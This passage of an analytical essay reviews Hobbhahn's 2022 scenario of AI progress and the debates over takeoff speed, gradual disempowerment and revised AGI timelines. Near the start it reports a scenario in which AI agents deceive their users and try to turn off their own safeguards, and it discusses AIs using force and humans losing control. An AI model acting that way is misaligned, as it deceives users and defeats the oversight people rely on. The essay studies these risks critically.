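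The reason for carrying on also differs. In the 2022 story, companies take gambles that can be bad for society. In the later scenario, the early systems do more good than harm, even counting accidents, some of them fatal. AI agents regularly deceive their users and try to turn off their own safeguards, but developers dismiss this because the agents are "really good at coding". The developers are right about their current systems, but they are about to build artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and do not know how to control it. Nobody slows down, because at least three companies are within six months of one another and the United States and China each fear that the other will build it first.

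This scenario poses a harder problem than the 2022 story. Making companies pay for the damage they cause could discourage a bad gamble, but here a company could pay for every accident so far and still make a profit. Governments would have to act against a danger that is not yet visible in the damage. The scenario is also hard to test in advance, because people would see a long run of tolerable accidents whether AI was reasonably safe or a catastrophe was coming.

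### Losing control without a revolt

Whether the 2022 story ends well depends on the goals and values of the AIs that make most decisions by then. Some AIs have used force, but people have also voluntarily handed over a lot of control. Operators stop examining an AI's plans in detail and simply approve them because they are usually right. Air forces first let AI help pilots lock on to targets, then let it decide when to shoot, and finally let it more or less fly the jet.

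Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control in this way even if no AI ever sought power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because both need people. Workers' pay has made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Businesses therefore produce what people want, and people can pay for it mainly because they work. If AI does the work, most people lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to listen to its citizens. People could try to protect themselves through politics, but the companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

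Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain comfortable while their share of economic power shrinks, and a worse one, in which people struggle to afford basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Hobbhahn's cheerful 2040s look like the milder outcome, but he gives no reason why it could not turn into the worse one.

Oil states provide some evidence of what happens when a government does not depend much on its citizens' work. Oil money has helped many autocrats stay in power, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions may therefore survive long after the government's incentive to maintain them weakens. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still needs people to run its offices, businesses and army.

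Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this loss of influence. Hobbhahn's condition for a good future is stricter because it requires AI to act consistently in humanity's interest. If most AIs did that, they would presumably help people keep their influence. But a company that pays for an AI usually wants it to serve the company, and in the story, building any other kind earns little money.

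## The dispute over how fast the change would come, and Hobbhahn's revisions

*The next decades might be wild* received about 175 points from readers on LessWrong and 130 on the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong users later voted on the best posts of 2022. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), 168 of that year's 5,330 posts reached the final vote. Hobbhahn's story came 101st, and his revision of the biological anchors model came 152nd.

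Hobbhahn told Stefan Schubert that many people who followed AI closely would expect slower progress than the story described. But several critics thought the story's pace of change was too slow. One LessWrong commenter wrote that the dates were too late by a factor of about three, because people would soon ask an AI directly to do tasks that now require software, such as paying employees every other Friday. Jens Brandt found the story too conservative because it left out how AI might interact with other technologies, such as space travel and self-replicating machines. Hobbhahn replied that he had focused mostly on AI to avoid making the post even longer.

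### Kokotajlo's objection

The most important criticism came from Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own story had inspired Hobbhahn's. He praised the exercise but thought its 2020s looked like a decade in which AI progress had halted. In the scenario, AI systems of the 2020s write code for new AI systems, generate their training data and supervise their training. In the 2030s, they choose their own research projects while other AIs check the work. Kokotajlo asked why all this automated research did not speed up AI progress, and why superintelligence still took another 10 to 20 years.

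Hobbhahn expected takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, to last less than a year after AGI and possibly only hours. Part of his reasoning was that AI is better at some tasks than at others, so by the time it matches professionals at the last few tasks, it will far surpass them at many others. He thought takeoff might be slower if the most powerful companies or governments agreed to slow down, or if the only way to improve AI further was larger and longer training runs, which could stretch takeoff to two or three years.

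Hobbhahn gave three answers. He expected an adoption lag, a delay between showing that AI can do something and using it widely in the economy. He also thought that computation limits intelligence, so a hundredfold increase might come quickly but a ten-thousandfold increase would not. And he considered 2032 to 2035 the most likely time for TAI, a little before his median of 2036. (The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as his did.)

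The adoption lag explains why the economy might change slowly, but not why AI research would. An AI company can use its own models without first convincing customers. Anthropic, for example, handed most of its programming to Claude in little more than a year. The earlier date also does not answer Kokotajlo's question, which was mainly about the years after AGI.

The argument about computation is better. A ten-thousandfold increase requires about 13 doublings. At Hobbhahn's best-guess rates for algorithms and hardware, that would take almost 13 years, or about nine if spending on training also doubled every two years. This is roughly the length of the delay in the story. But effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate a ten-thousandfold increase takes just under four years, even without extra help from automated research. Spending cannot keep growing this fast forever,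 and more effective compute is not the same as more intelligence. Still, the measured rate fits Kokotajlo's slower case of two or three years better than it fits the story.

### Whether anyone would agree that AGI had arrived

A commenter called Richard was confused by Kokotajlo's division of time into before and after AGI. He expected people to argue for months or even years about whether AGI existed. If takeoff lasts only weeks, it could be over before they agree that it has started.

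Kokotajlo answered that by AGI he meant AI that can do every relevant intellectual task human professionals can do, but more cheaply and quickly. Richard did not find this definition helpful because the date of AGI would depend on the last few tasks, which might be completely uninteresting. Two people who agree about what AI can do could then disagree by years about when AGI arrived. Kokotajlo thought the word "relevant" solved this problem. He mainly meant tasks needed to take over the world, or to speed up AI research enough to produce another system that could. He thought people with a broader idea of relevance might date AGI a few hours or several months later than he did, and that a gap of several years was possible but unlikely.

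The evidence from 2026 supports Richard on this point. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists among its evidence a mathematics breakthrough by OpenAI and AI's continued difficulty running a business. Someone who counts running a business as a relevant task will therefore expect AGI later than someone who only cares about research, possibly much later. Kokotajlo's narrower test avoids some of this problem because it focuses on the ability to do AI research.

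### Does the story follow its own exponential?

Another reader complained that Hobbhahn praises exponential growth but does not follow it in the story. Figures in Hobbhahn's closing remarks can test this. To show how wild the changes could be, he asks readers to imagine an AI that can do 10% of economic tasks in 2030 and 50% in 2040, which amounts to doubling every 4.3 years. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double about three times as fast.

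But a share of tasks cannot grow exponentially for long, because it has to stop at 100%. At one doubling every 4.3 years, it would get there in 2044. An S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle and flattens towards the end, makes more sense. On the most common such curve, the logistic curve, the odds (the share divided by the remainder) grow exponentially. A rise from 10% to 50% takes the odds from 1 in 9 parts, or 1/9, to 1, a ninefold increase. Another ninefold increase by 2050 would bring the share to 90%. This is close to how the story ends, with AI doing more than half of the world's work in the 2040s and nearly all of it after 2050.

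The figures fit the late 2030s less well, since by then the story already has an AI for every task that a human expert can do. They also leave Kokotajlo's question open, because the odds on a logistic curve grow at a constant rate, so the curve doesn't account for AI research speeding up once AI does most of it.

### Hobbhahn's revisions

Hobbhahn came to agree that the story was too slow. In early April 2023, less than four months after publishing it, he added a note that he expected many of the events it placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030. In his median world, an AI would effectively run a large multinational like Google, making most of the major decisions even if it was not legally the chief executive. When a reader responded with "Nice!", he replied that the change seemed "pretty worrying" to him.

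In a later review of the story, Hobbhahn wrote that almost everything in it would take half as long or less. Halving the times, counted from December 2022, moves the end of the story's first period from 2030 to mid-2026, economic growth of 10% a year from 2040 to 2031, and the world with more AGIs than humans from 2050 to about 2036.

In December 2023 he also updated *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. His median for AGI was now 2030 or earlier, and even his aggressive version of the model seemed too conservative to him. He had underestimated hardware progress because he had looked at how fast chips do high-precision arithmetic, while AI developers mostly use lower precision, which is much faster. He was less sure about TAI, because he had conflicting beliefs about how powerful AI would affect the economy.

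Hobbhahn gave Kokotajlo much of the credit. He said Kokotajlo seemed to have had consistently better intuitions about timelines than Hobbhahn himself or anyone else he knew of, and that Kokotajlo's arguments had persuaded him to shorten his own timelines several times. Hobbhahn thought it was still too early to be sure who was right, but so far events seemed closer to Kokotajlo's predictions than to his own.

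In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Hobbhahn called it plausible that by 2027 AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company without any loss of capability. He worried that so few people had published a detailed plan for reducing the risks if this happened.

Some of these dates have now passed. In December 2023 Hobbhahn put a substantial probability on the claim that an AI able to automate most current jobs would appear before 2026, but none did. According to 80,000 Hours, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" as late as October 2025. Two months later he called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", but he was talking about programming, not most jobs. In 2022 Hobbhahn had also thought that a model like GPT-5 could be transformative, though this was not his median view. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it did not transform the economy.

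We can't infer much about his judgement from these misses, because he never said either event was more likely than not. If he gave the first a 20% chance, for example, forecasts like it should fail four times out of five. The halved schedule is a better test, and it has been fairly accurate for programming, at least at Anthropic. An AI in charge of Google still looks some way off if AI struggles to run much simpler businesses.

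### Would automated research lead to a fast takeoff?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, later wrote their own fast-takeoff scenario, *AI 2027* (2025). In it, AI becomes better than any human programmer, then better than any AI researcher, and then superintelligent, all within months in 2027. According to Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, they expected a superhuman programmer to arrive about a year and a half later than in the scenario. In September 2025, Kokotajlo argued that AGI could arrive by 2029.

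For this to happen, AI has to do more and more of the work of improving AI. In their review of 2026, 80,000 Hours discuss whether AI is starting to build itself and answer "maybe". Research staff at Anthropic think AI has raised their output about fourfold, but someone who writes code four times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

Automating a small part of the work does not speed up research very much. Suppose AI did a quarter of it instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace. The whole project would then go about 1.33 times as fast. With a share of 90% it would go ten times as fast, so most of the gain comes near the end. This is one reason why progress could look fairly ordinary for years and then accelerate sharply. (The calculation leaves out extra experiments that nobody would have had time for without AI, so the true gain could be larger.)

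AI could also speed up research a good deal without setting off an intelligence explosion, for example if it wrote code very well but had few good ideas about what to try next. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI improving itself probably won't set off an explosion, though he finds one credible, and that AGI could easily be more than ten years away. Even without an explosion, progress in Hobbhahn's 2030s should be visibly faster than in his 2020s, because by then AI systems choose and carry out much of the research.

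### The case for slow adoption

The best-known defence of Hobbhahn's point about adoption is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. The last step can take decades. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially in fields like medicine where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that AI could improve itself very quickly, because it has to learn many things by trying them in the real world.

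The *AI 2027* team replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025) that many people start using AI at work without waiting for their employers to reorganise and, more importantly, that AI companies can automate their own research long before hospitals or banks have changed much. On this view, slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection against a fast takeoff, and AI might already be superintelligent by the time most of the economy adopts it.

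This reply seems right about research on algorithms, which mostly happens on computers. It is less convincing about the physical world, where even a superintelligence would have to build factories and wait for medical trial results. Superintelligence could therefore arrive soon while 10% annual growth takes much longer, which may be why Hobbhahn found AGI easier to date than TAI.

People could also choose a slower takeoff. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo discussed "AI 2040: Plan A", his team's proposal to replace the race to superintelligence with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. He stressed that it was not a prediction. Under the plan, the change would take about as many years as in Hobbhahn's story, but the reason would be an agreement to slow down, one of the two exceptions Kokotajlo had allowed for in 2022.
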